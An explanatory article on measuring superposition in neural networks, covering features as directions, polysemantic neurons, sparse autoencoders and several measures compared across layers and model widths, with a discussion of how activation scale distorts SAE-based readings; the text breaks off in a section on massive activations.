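# Comparing measured superposition across layers, model widths and architectures

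## What superposition is and what it means to compare it

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word ends a sentence". Superposition is one of the main obstacles in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, because the layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how much superposition trained networks contain and to compare the measurements across layers, model sizes and architectures.

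### Features as directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. If a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, the entries are called neurons. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

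An activation can also be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer, with its list of numbers as the coordinates. Most work on superposition assumes that every feature has a direction in this space. The activation on a given input is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites word vectors as evidence, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The assumption may not hold for every feature. Some language models seem to represent days and months on a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction, though the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that interpretation as contested. A claim of superposition requires only that the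 features in question have directions.

Nobody has settled what counts as one feature. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, take a feature to be a property that most people would recognize. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, because they want to include properties that no person would think of. For example, a small network may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Whether that counts as one feature or three depends on the definition.

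### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, so when two features' directions are at right angles, neither feature affects the other's reading. A third direction must overlap with at least one of the first two. Interference is the error in a feature's reading caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

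Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions of length 1 at angles of 120°, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues also found in small trained networks. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. Suppose that features can only be absent or positive, and that the reading passes through a ReLU. For features of strength 1 the results are:

| Active features | Dot products with the three directions | After the ReLU | Outcome |
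|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | Exact |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | Right features, half strength |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Same as no features at all |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is exactly zero, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

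The arrangement therefore helps only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three were active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, all three would be active together on about one input in a million. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing an additional feature lowers one part of the training loss, while overlap between directions raises another, and overlap raises the loss less when features are sparse.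 Without the ReLU, adding a feature that overlaps with others never lowers the total loss. Larger layers have room for far more features than these examples suggest, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Measured superposition depends as much on the decoder, the rule used to read features back from a layer, as on how the layer stores them. Shi and colleagues put two features into a single dimension, pointing opposite ways. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, a ReLU decoder recovers about 95 percent of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers only half, however rare the features are. A linear measurement would miss features that the layer does store. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a two-part definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson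 and colleagues, 2026), under which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder recovers each one to within a stated tolerance. Any figure for "features per dimension" thus depends on the choice of decoder, tolerance and inputs.

Overlap can also be useful. When Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, words that tend to occur together received similar directions. The presence of "December" then raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. A measure that treats all overlap as harmful would overstate the harm in such a layer.

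### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several, but finding polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that a layer is in superposition.

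Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as a two-neuron layer shows. Suppose one feature lies along each neuron's axis, so both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes the first neuron's activation 0.71 times the first feature minus 0.71 times the second, and the second neuron's activation 0.71 times their sum. Both neurons now respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both features, so the layer represents two features in two dimensions without superposition.

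Trained networks can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, even when rotation is not the cause. Bricken and colleagues trained networks whose activations were extremely sparse, in the limit with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a short calculation. Suppose there is a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network gets that case right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favors the neuron that fires for two features.

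According to Gurnee and colleagues, a single neuron can be enough to establish polysemanticity, but superposition is a property of a whole layer, and establishing it conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained network comes from superposition and how much from other causes. A count of polysemantic neurons is at best indirect evidence of superposition.

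### Where researchers measure

Most of the networks in these comparisons are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the token embedding. That vector begins the residual stream, a running sum with *m* entries for each token, where *m* is the model dimension. A series of blocks then adds to this sum, each using an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer gathers information from the current token and earlier ones and adds the result, called the attention output, to the stream. The MLP layer works on one token at a time. It expands the stream's *m* entries into a longer list, commonly four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and adds a result of length *m* back to the stream. After the last block, the output head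 converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

Researchers measure superposition at all of these points, and measurements from different points do not mean the same thing. Only the MLP layers have neurons in the strict sense. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every layer that reads from it or writes to it leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no reason for features to line up with the stream's individual entries. We should expect those entries to be polysemantic with or without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that superposition also serves different purposes in the stream and the MLP layers. The stream stores features that earlier layers computed, and the interference between two of them is just the overlap of their directions. MLP neurons compute new features, and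 their nonlinearity adds interference that is much less well understood. The output head has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. These directions are visible in the weights, so their overlap is easy to measure, but we can infer little from it about the intermediate layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

The examples with two dimensions start from known directions. In a trained network researchers have the activations and must estimate the directions. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a few entries of a larger learned dictionary. It takes an activation *x* with *N* entries, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. The output is a list *z* of *D* numbers, usually many more than *N*. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with a direction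 of its own in the layer's space, and the SAE adds up these directions, weighted by *z*, to produce a reconstruction *x′*. Training minimizes a loss that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, write in its basic form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{D} |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, which the researcher chooses. Without the second term, an SAE with enough latents could rebuild *x* perfectly by making a positive and a negative copy of every neuron, which would be uninformative. This second term pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and a larger λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse.

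Each latent is meant to match one feature of the network, but the method does not guarantee this. The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. These sizes do not measure how many features the layer has. Any count made with an SAE depends on such choices, so Bereska and colleagues trust comparisons between networks measured with identical settings but distrust the absolute numbers.

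### Why compare

The most immediate reason for comparing superposition is to learn where a network is hardest to interpret. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time can go wrong without warning. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in a language model with 70 million parameters, the numbers set by training. Of the neuron's 20 strongest responses in ten billion tokens of text, 16 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those examples alone would suggest a simple but wrong interpretation, because the neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases. If researchers find that some layers have much more superposition than others, they know where to distrust such simple interpretations.

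A second reason to compare superposition is that models are getting larger. Larger networks have more room to represent features, but they also learn rarer ones, and we can't tell by argument alone whether the room or the number of features grows faster. If larger networks gave more features a neuron of their own, they would be easier to interpret.

Some researchers hope to build networks that are easier to interpret. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), replacing the usual nonlinear function with a softmax linear unit increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made other neurons harder to interpret. A more recent approach starts with an interpretable network and compresses it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,024 ordinary neurons learn to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparsely active ones, so that researchers can watch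 polysemanticity appear and compare the result with the original layer. However, experiments with extreme sparsity by Bricken and colleagues show that a design can remove superposition and still leave neurons as hard to interpret as before.

In the best-known of these comparisons, Gurnee and colleagues studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They concluded that early layers pack many features into shared neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to single features, such as French text or Python code.

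The pattern of dense early layers and sparser middle ones that Gurnee and colleagues found may come from the measurements rather than the networks. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examined words with several meanings, such as "bank", in nine models. Two sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more of the same neurons than two sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. Common measures would attribute that overlap to superposition, although it may only reflect the repeated word. In GPT-2, the excess overlap due to the word itself, as a fraction of the full range of overlap, fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. A measure that mistakes repeated words for superposition could therefore report more of it in early layers even if every layer had the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues used other tests, so this does not refute their finding.

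## Measures that have been compared across networks

Ait Hou and Hwa counted the neurons that two sentences both activate. Researchers have also compared trained networks with five other measures: how well a classifier detects a feature from only a few neurons, how large each neuron's weights and bias are, how an SAE's activation spreads over its latents, how much the rows of the output head overlap, and how many neurons someone can explain. Some measures need labeled text, while others need only the weights. The measures use different units, and for several, the score of a layer with no superposition is not obvious.

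### Sparse probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. For a property such as "this text is in French", Gurnee and colleagues collected labeled examples, recorded an MLP layer's neuron activations after the nonlinear function, and fitted a logistic regression with at most *k* nonzero weights, so that each probe could use at most *k* neurons. They scored each probe on held-out examples with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and *R* is the share of examples with the property that it detects. Repeating this for values of *k* from 256 down to 1 gives a curve that shows how many neurons a probe needs to detect the property.

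Testing every possible set of *k* neurons quickly becomes impractical. A layer of the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons, which makes about two million possible pairs and far too many larger sets to try. A faster method is to rank neurons by the difference between their average activation with the property and without it, and keep the top *k*. Gurnee and colleagues tried five methods and found that they performed similarly. Averaged over models and features, at the best layer for each, a single neuron reached an F1 of 0.82 to 0.83 and eight neurons reached 0.89 to 0.91. But a neuron picked at random reached 0.57 and eight random neurons reached 0.76, so a decent score for a small probe is weak evidence that those neurons are dedicated to the feature.

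F1 should be low at *k* = 1 and rise with *k* if several polysemantic neurons jointly represent a feature, whereas it would already be at its highest at *k* = 1 if every feature had its own neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that responded more to the phrase "social security" than to either word in other contexts. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations.

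The same curve can arise without superposition. In the two-neuron layer whose features lie at 45° to the neurons, a probe for either feature does badly with one neuron and perfectly with two. To test whether something similar explained their results, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each two-word phrase in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model with the 50 best directions after a random mixing of the neurons. The neurons predicted better, which counts against an arbitrary rotation as the explanation. They also argue, without relying on the probes, that there are more features than neurons, because GPT-3 can probably recognize more people than it has neurons (about five million), and recognizing a name spread over several tokens takes a nonlinear step.

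A probe for a feature composed of other features also needs several neurons. Some neurons in the study responded to the names of athletes in a particular sport, so a probe for "athlete" would need several of them even if each were monosemantic. We can detect this case because only one of those neurons fires for a given athlete, whereas neurons that jointly represent a feature in superposition fire together. The check fails when the composite feature is an intersection. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a network could represent a living female soccer player with three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". All three would fire together, as they would in superposition, and a probe for the combination would do badly at *k* = 1 and well at *k* = 3, so the curve of F1 against *k* does not distinguish the two cases.

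High scores at *k* = 1 also need careful interpretation, because they depend on which examples without the property are used. For each two-word phrase, the study used 2,000 examples of the phrase and 8,000 in which one of its words appeared with a different partner. A neuron can pass that test and still respond to many phrases that weren't tested. Another neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest. The *k* = 1 test is also not quite the same in every network. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, eight times as many as in the smallest, so the probe has more chances to find one that happens to fit.

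### The weight signature

Gurnee and colleagues also used a measure that requires no text. For each MLP neuron, they multiplied the norm (length) of its input weights by its bias, the constant the neuron adds before the nonlinear function. They took a strongly negative product, which means large weights and a negative bias, as a sign of superposition.

The reasoning comes from a toy model with *n* features of which exactly one is present at a time. Two-word phrases behave this way, since the current token and the one before it can form only one phrase. Suppose that the network stores these features in two dimensions, as *n* directions of length α spaced equally around a circle, and reads them back with the same weights, a bias *b* and a ReLU. When feature *i* is present with strength 1, the reading for feature *j* before the ReLU is

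$$\alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,|i-j|}{n}\right) + b$$

For exact recovery, the reading must be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its nearest neighbors on the circle. The other readings are then negative, and the ReLU removes them. The two conditions give

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$$

| Features in two dimensions (*n*) | Weight norm (α) | Bias (*b*) | Product |
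|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | about −11,400 |

As the circle fills up, neighboring directions become nearly parallel. The weights must grow to keep a gap of 1 between a feature's own reading and its neighbor's, and the bias must cancel nearly everything else. (The formula that Gurnee and colleagues print for the product is actually the bias alone, but the full product falls with *n* as well.)

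Two features at right angles, with no superposition, need a norm of 1 and a bias of 0, so the product of norm and bias is 0. Four features in two opposite pairs have the same product, so the signature doesn't detect the mildest kind of superposition, even in its own toy model.

Gurnee and colleagues are right to call this product only suggestive evidence of superposition. The toy model has one neuron for each feature, so it describes how a layer reads features stored in the residual stream, not how a layer computes more features than it has neurons, although they expect that computation to require the same removal of interference. Other causes could produce large weights and negative biases, and features that are not simply on or off, or that can occur together, might be in superposition without producing them. The product also depends on the scale of a neuron's inputs, which can change without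 changing what the network computes, so no known value of the product corresponds to no superposition in a trained network.

### The entropy of SAE activations

The measure of Bereska and colleagues is the only one of the five that produces a number of features per dimension. They run an SAE on a layer's activations over many inputs and add up the activation of each latent. Dividing by the total over all latents gives latent *i* its share

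$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{s} |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s} |z_{j,s}|}$$

where *z*ᵢ,ₛ is the activation of latent *i* on input *s*. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the activation spreads over the latents. Its exponential is the number of effective features, *F*, and dividing *F* by the number of dimensions *N* gives the superposition ratio ψ:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

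*F* is the number of latents with equal shares that would give the same entropy as the actual shares. It ranges from 1 to the size of the dictionary.

For example, suppose two layers each have two neurons and an SAE with four latents. In layer A, every latent has a share of ¼, so the entropy is ln 4, *F* = 4 and ψ = 2. In layer B, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × ln(1/0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.94, which gives *F* ≈ 2.56 and ψ ≈ 1.28. Counting the latents that are ever active would give four for both layers.

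The sparsity term in the SAE's loss penalizes total activation, so Bereska and colleagues use it as their measure and treat it as a limited resource divided among the latents. Squaring the activations would give too much weight to outliers, taking each latent's maximum would ignore how often it is active, and counting its active inputs would ignore how strongly it is active.

The choice of entropy can determine whether a layer counts as being in superposition. Ecologists use the same formula to compute the effective number of species in a habitat. It belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. The Hill number of order 0 counts every species present, order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, and order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For layer B these are 4, 2.56 and 1.92. Dividing by the layer's two neurons gives 2,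 1.28 and 0.96, so layer B would not be in superposition by the order 2 measure. Bereska and colleagues prefer entropy for its mathematical properties. For example, the entropies of independent sets of features add up. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing how to summarize a list of shares, but they have no connection to the geometry of the layer.

Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so they take ψ above 1 to mean superposition. A layer with one equally used feature per neuron has ψ = 1, and unequal use lowers ψ below 1. But a layer in superposition can also have ψ below 1. If three features share two dimensions and the SAE recovers them with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, *F* is about 1.48 and ψ about 0.74. Bereska and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that a network with 1,000 interpretable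 features might have only 50 effective ones if most are rarely active.

ψ can also overstate superposition. A latent's activation cannot be negative, and these SAEs add no constant to their reconstructions, so a feature that takes both positive and negative values requires two latents with opposite directions. Two such features at right angles, each positive as much as negative, would produce four equal shares and ψ = 2, the same value as layer A. Splitting one feature among several latents also raises ψ, so ψ depends on the size of the dictionary.

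### Two checks of the entropy measure

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, in which superposition can be observed directly. They trained 100 of these models, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before it, and across the models the features ranged from almost always present to almost always absent. For each model, they collected 10,000 activations and trained an SAE with 40 latents. A toy model's weights contain the direction of every feature, so the researchers could compute a reference value of ψ without an SAE. The values of ψ obtained through the SAEs correlated with these reference values at 0.94.

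They ran the same test on an alternative measure, the sum of a layer's squared weights divided by its number of neurons. It tracked superposition well when they computed it from the toy model's weights. When they computed it from the SAE's weights, as one would have to do for a real network, it gave values from 0.1 to 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4.

A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that the measure puts small networks in roughly the right order, but it is no evidence that the absolute values are right, because a measure that always gave double the true value would correlate perfectly. The reference is also a summary of the weights, not a count of the features that a decoder can recover. The agreement held over most of the settings tested, but got worse when the sparsity penalty was extreme and when the dictionary was too small for the features or large enough to split them.

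For the other check, Bereska and colleagues used transformers with known algorithms. With Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, they built one model that reverses a sequence of up to five symbols and another that sorts it. They compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and measured *F* each time with an SAE of 100 latents. *F* settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, both in the compiled models and in transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. At the compiled reversal model's full 45 dimensions, ψ was about 0.3. As the dimensions decreased, ψ rose toward 1 and stopped there. With still fewer dimensions, *F* fell along with *N*, and eventually the models could no longer do the task.

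Bereska and colleagues suggest that superposition didn't appear because the tasks lack sparse features. Reversing a sequence uses much the same features on every input, so interference would be constant. The theory predicts no superposition in that case. The loss of accuracy below the line *F* = *N* is some independent evidence that *F* tracks a real limit. But they had hoped to use these models to test the measure at many levels of superposition, and they tested it only where there was little or none. Nobody has shown that ψ = 2 in a trained network means twice as many features as dimensions.

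That is one reason they trust comparisons more than absolute numbers, though they allow that the numbers from these small algorithmic tasks may be meaningful in themselves. Some latents may correspond to nothing the network uses, which inflates *F*, while an SAE that reconstructs activations poorly may deflate it. The entropy also treats latents as if they carried independent information, although features are often correlated. If two networks or layers have the same biases, we can still compare their ψ, but we can be less confident that ψ > 1 means that either is in superposition.

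### Overlap in the output head

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided having to find features by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row of *m* weights in the output head as its direction. They divided each row by its length, took the dot product of every pair of rows as their overlap, and averaged the squared overlaps. They squared the overlaps because, in their toy model, interference between two features contributes to the loss in proportion to the square of their overlap.

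If there were no superposition, the *m* most frequent tokens would have directions at right angles, every other row would be zero, and the average would be 0. A language model would then have no way to predict most of its vocabulary. Once every token has a nonzero row, there is a minimum. From a bound on total overlap that Shi and colleagues state, it follows that the average squared overlap among *n* directions in *m* dimensions is at least

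$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

The lowest possible average squared overlap between 50,000 token directions in 1,000 dimensions is 0.00098. Random directions average about 0.001. This is because the squared overlaps of a random direction with *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/*m*. From an average near 1/*m*, we can conclude that training hasn't bunched the tokens together much, but not that it arranged them well. We can also conclude that the tokens share dimensions, which we already knew from the size of the vocabulary. If we compare this average between models of different widths, we are mostly comparing the widths, unless we measure each average against its own minimum.

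Dividing by the length of the row also has a drawback, since a token whose row is almost zero then counts as much as any other. In their toy models, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by counting a feature as represented if its row was longer than ½, which worked because the lengths clustered near 0 and 1. The share of features represented is about *m*/*n* without superposition and close to 1 with strong superposition. For language models, they looked at row lengths alongside the overlaps.

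Squaring an overlap discards its sign, so the average counts useful positive overlaps as interference, along with negative overlaps that a ReLU would remove. For example, Liu and colleagues note that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training tends to pull their directions together.

### The share of neurons that someone can explain

Interpretability researchers most want to know how many neurons they can understand, and some have tried to count them. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description, such as "mentions of French cities". A stricter version also tests how well the description predicts the neuron's activity on other text. The result is the percentage of neurons with an acceptable description. Researchers evaluated softmax linear units using human judgments of this kind, and Gurnee and colleagues propose sparse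 probes as an automatic alternative.

If every neuron had one feature, and people could recognize all of those features, the share of neurons with an explanation would be 100 percent. A lower share could result from superposition, a rotation, another cause of polysemantic neurons, or features that nobody thought of. The share also doesn't measure how many features there are, because it counts only neurons. A layer in which 40 percent of neurons have an explanation might have slightly more features than neurons or a hundred times more.

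A bigger difficulty is that people find explanations for things that have none. In a 2021 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT, an early language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for 25 coordinates, 82 percent of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The rate for random directions was high because sentences that lie far out in any direction of the model's activation space tend to resemble each other. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of text. The samples were small, and the coordinates came from the final layer's output, not from MLP neurons. Still, a percentage of explained neurons means little without the same percentage for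 random directions.

That control is still needed when automated scores replace human judges. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

There is also no agreed rule for what counts as a single explanation. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which have a meaning in common, from one that responds to dice and poetry, which do not. They admit that the distinction is subjective for now. Descriptions can also change under closer study. When they looked at every token in the vocabulary, the neurons they had described as responding to types of athletes responded to the sports in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to be about Canada.

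### The packing degree

None of the five measures asks directly how many features a layer lets us recover. For that we need to fix the features in advance, as one can in a toy model. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how much of a dimension each feature receives. They call this its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

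where *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. Each of the three features at 120° has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. These add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never be higher. That makes the total useless for detecting superposition, because two features at right angles also add up to 2. Only the fractional values of individual features reveal that they share dimensions. Capacity also depends only on directions, and leaves open whether any decoder could read the features back.

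The packing degree, which Shi and colleagues introduced in their survey, adds that requirement. Its inputs are a list of features with their directions and frequencies, a tolerance, and a class of decoders. We find the largest set of features in which each overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder from the class recovers all of them to within the tolerance. The packing degree is the number of features in that set divided by the number of dimensions.

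For the pair of features that point opposite ways in a single dimension, the packing degree depends heavily on the tolerance and the type of decoder, even though the layer and its features stay the same. When each feature is active 5 percent of the time, the ReLU decoder's exact score is 94.7 percent. Both features therefore pass with a tolerance of 10 percent, for a packing degree of 2, and fail with a tolerance of 5 percent, for a packing degree of 0. If only linear decoders are allowed, the packing degree is 0 for any tolerance below 50 percent.

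A layer without superposition has a packing degree of 0 rather than 1, because features at right angles do not overlap and so are not included in the set. Values above 1 mean that the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. Values between 0 and 1 can occur when some features overlap even though the layer has enough dimensions to represent them all without overlap.

The packing degree is the closest of these measures to the definition of superposition, but computing it for a trained language model requires a list of the model's features. If an SAE's latents served as the list, it would depend on the SAE's settings, as ψ does. Shi and colleagues illustrate the packing degree with toy examples small enough to solve by hand.

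### When two readings are in the same unit

All six quantities can be computed for two different networks, but the values are comparable only if the networks match in certain respects.

| Measure | What it counts | Value with no superposition | Two networks' values are in the same unit if they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probes | F1 of a classifier that uses at most *k* neurons | High at *k* = 1 if features line up with neurons; otherwise no fixed value | Labeled text, *k* and the method of choosing neurons |
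| Weight signature | Norm of a neuron's input weights times its bias | 0 in the toy model; unknown in trained networks | The nonlinear function and the scale of the inputs |
| SAE entropy (ψ) | Effective features per dimension | 1 or less, if each latent matches one feature | SAE design and settings, input text, and the part of the network measured |
| Output head overlap | Average squared overlap between token directions | 0, with zero rows for all but *m* tokens | Vocabulary and width; if widths differ, compare each value with its own minimum |
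| Explained neurons | Share of neurons with an acceptable description | 100 percent if features line up with neurons and people recognize them | Judges, example texts and pass mark, with random directions as a control |
| Packing degree | Recoverable overlapping features per dimension | 0 | Feature list and frequencies, tolerance and class of decoders |

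## How activation scale and tokenizers change the reading

Values of ψ from two layers can be in different units even when the SAE settings are identical. The constant λ sets the penalty on latent activations, and the effect of a given λ depends on the size of the layer's activations. That size varies between layers and models for reasons mostly unrelated to how many features they represent. Models also differ in their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the same passage gives two models different inputs.

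### Why larger activations weaken the penalty

Suppose two layers represent the same features with the same directions, but one layer's activations are *c* times larger. An SAE for the smaller layer turns an activation *x* into latents *z* and a reconstruction *x′*. Multiplying the latents by *c* gives an SAE for the larger layer, with the reconstruction *cx′* and the loss

$$\lVert cx - cx' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |c z_i| = c^2\left(\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c} \sum_i |z_i|\right)$$

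The factor *c*² multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't change which SAE minimizes it. The best SAE for the larger layer at λ is therefore a scaled copy of the best SAE for the smaller layer at λ/*c*. If *c* = 10 and λ = 0.1, the larger layer gets a scaled copy of the SAE that the smaller one would get at λ = 0.01. If the penalty counted active latents instead of summing their activations, the equivalent λ for the smaller layer would be λ/*c*².

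The derivation assumes that every latent's direction has length 1. Without a constraint like this, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and prevented this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. They note that their λ of 5 is meaningful only relative to how they normalized the activations.

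The weaker penalty can raise ψ, as a small example shows. A layer has four dimensions and four features at right angles, each active alone on a quarter of the inputs, with strengths 2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. For a feature of strength *s*, the latent activation that minimizes (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z* is *s* − λ/2, or zero if *s* is below λ/2. At λ = 1 the SAE keeps only the strong feature, so *F* = 1 and ψ = 0.25. If every activation in the layer is multiplied by ten, the latent activations become 19.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5, which gives *F* ≈ 2.8 and ψ ≈ 0.7. The original and scaled layers have identical features and no superposition, but ψ is almost three times as high in the scaled layer.

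### How much activations differ in size

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the average norm rises across the layers of six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained for research. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it covers. If λ is the same at every layer, the effective penalty on an SAE at the last of these layers would be less than a quarter of the penalty at the first in Qwen3-8B-Base, and two thirds of it in Gemma-2-2B. This alone could make ψ change differently with depth in the two models. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports much larger growth, often several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. Part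 of the gap between these estimates may come from a few very large activations, which can dominate an average.

According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the stream grows because each layer adds its output to the stream, and the sum gets longer whenever that output points partly in the same direction as the stream. In the paper's experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of models designed to avoid this growth.

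The growth in activation norm has little effect on the model's computation. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, dividing the activation by its norm and multiplying each entry by a learned gain. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) swapped the directions of two tokens' activations and, separately, their norms. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping norms. So an SAE on the residual stream receives and penalizes the norm, which later layers mostly discard.

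Training settings also affect activation scale. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a point near its peak activation size. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the median activation fell by 11 percent over the period they compared, even at a constant learning rate. Without weight decay, it kept rising. Across runs, the peak size of the largest activations was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. Two models that differ only in weight decay could therefore get different values of ψ at the same λ.

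### A few very large activations

Many language models have massive activations, which create differences in scale that averages hide. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining them as entries above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They sit in a few fixed coordinates and on a few tokens, typically the first token or a punctuation mark. In Gemma 3 models they can exceed 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format.

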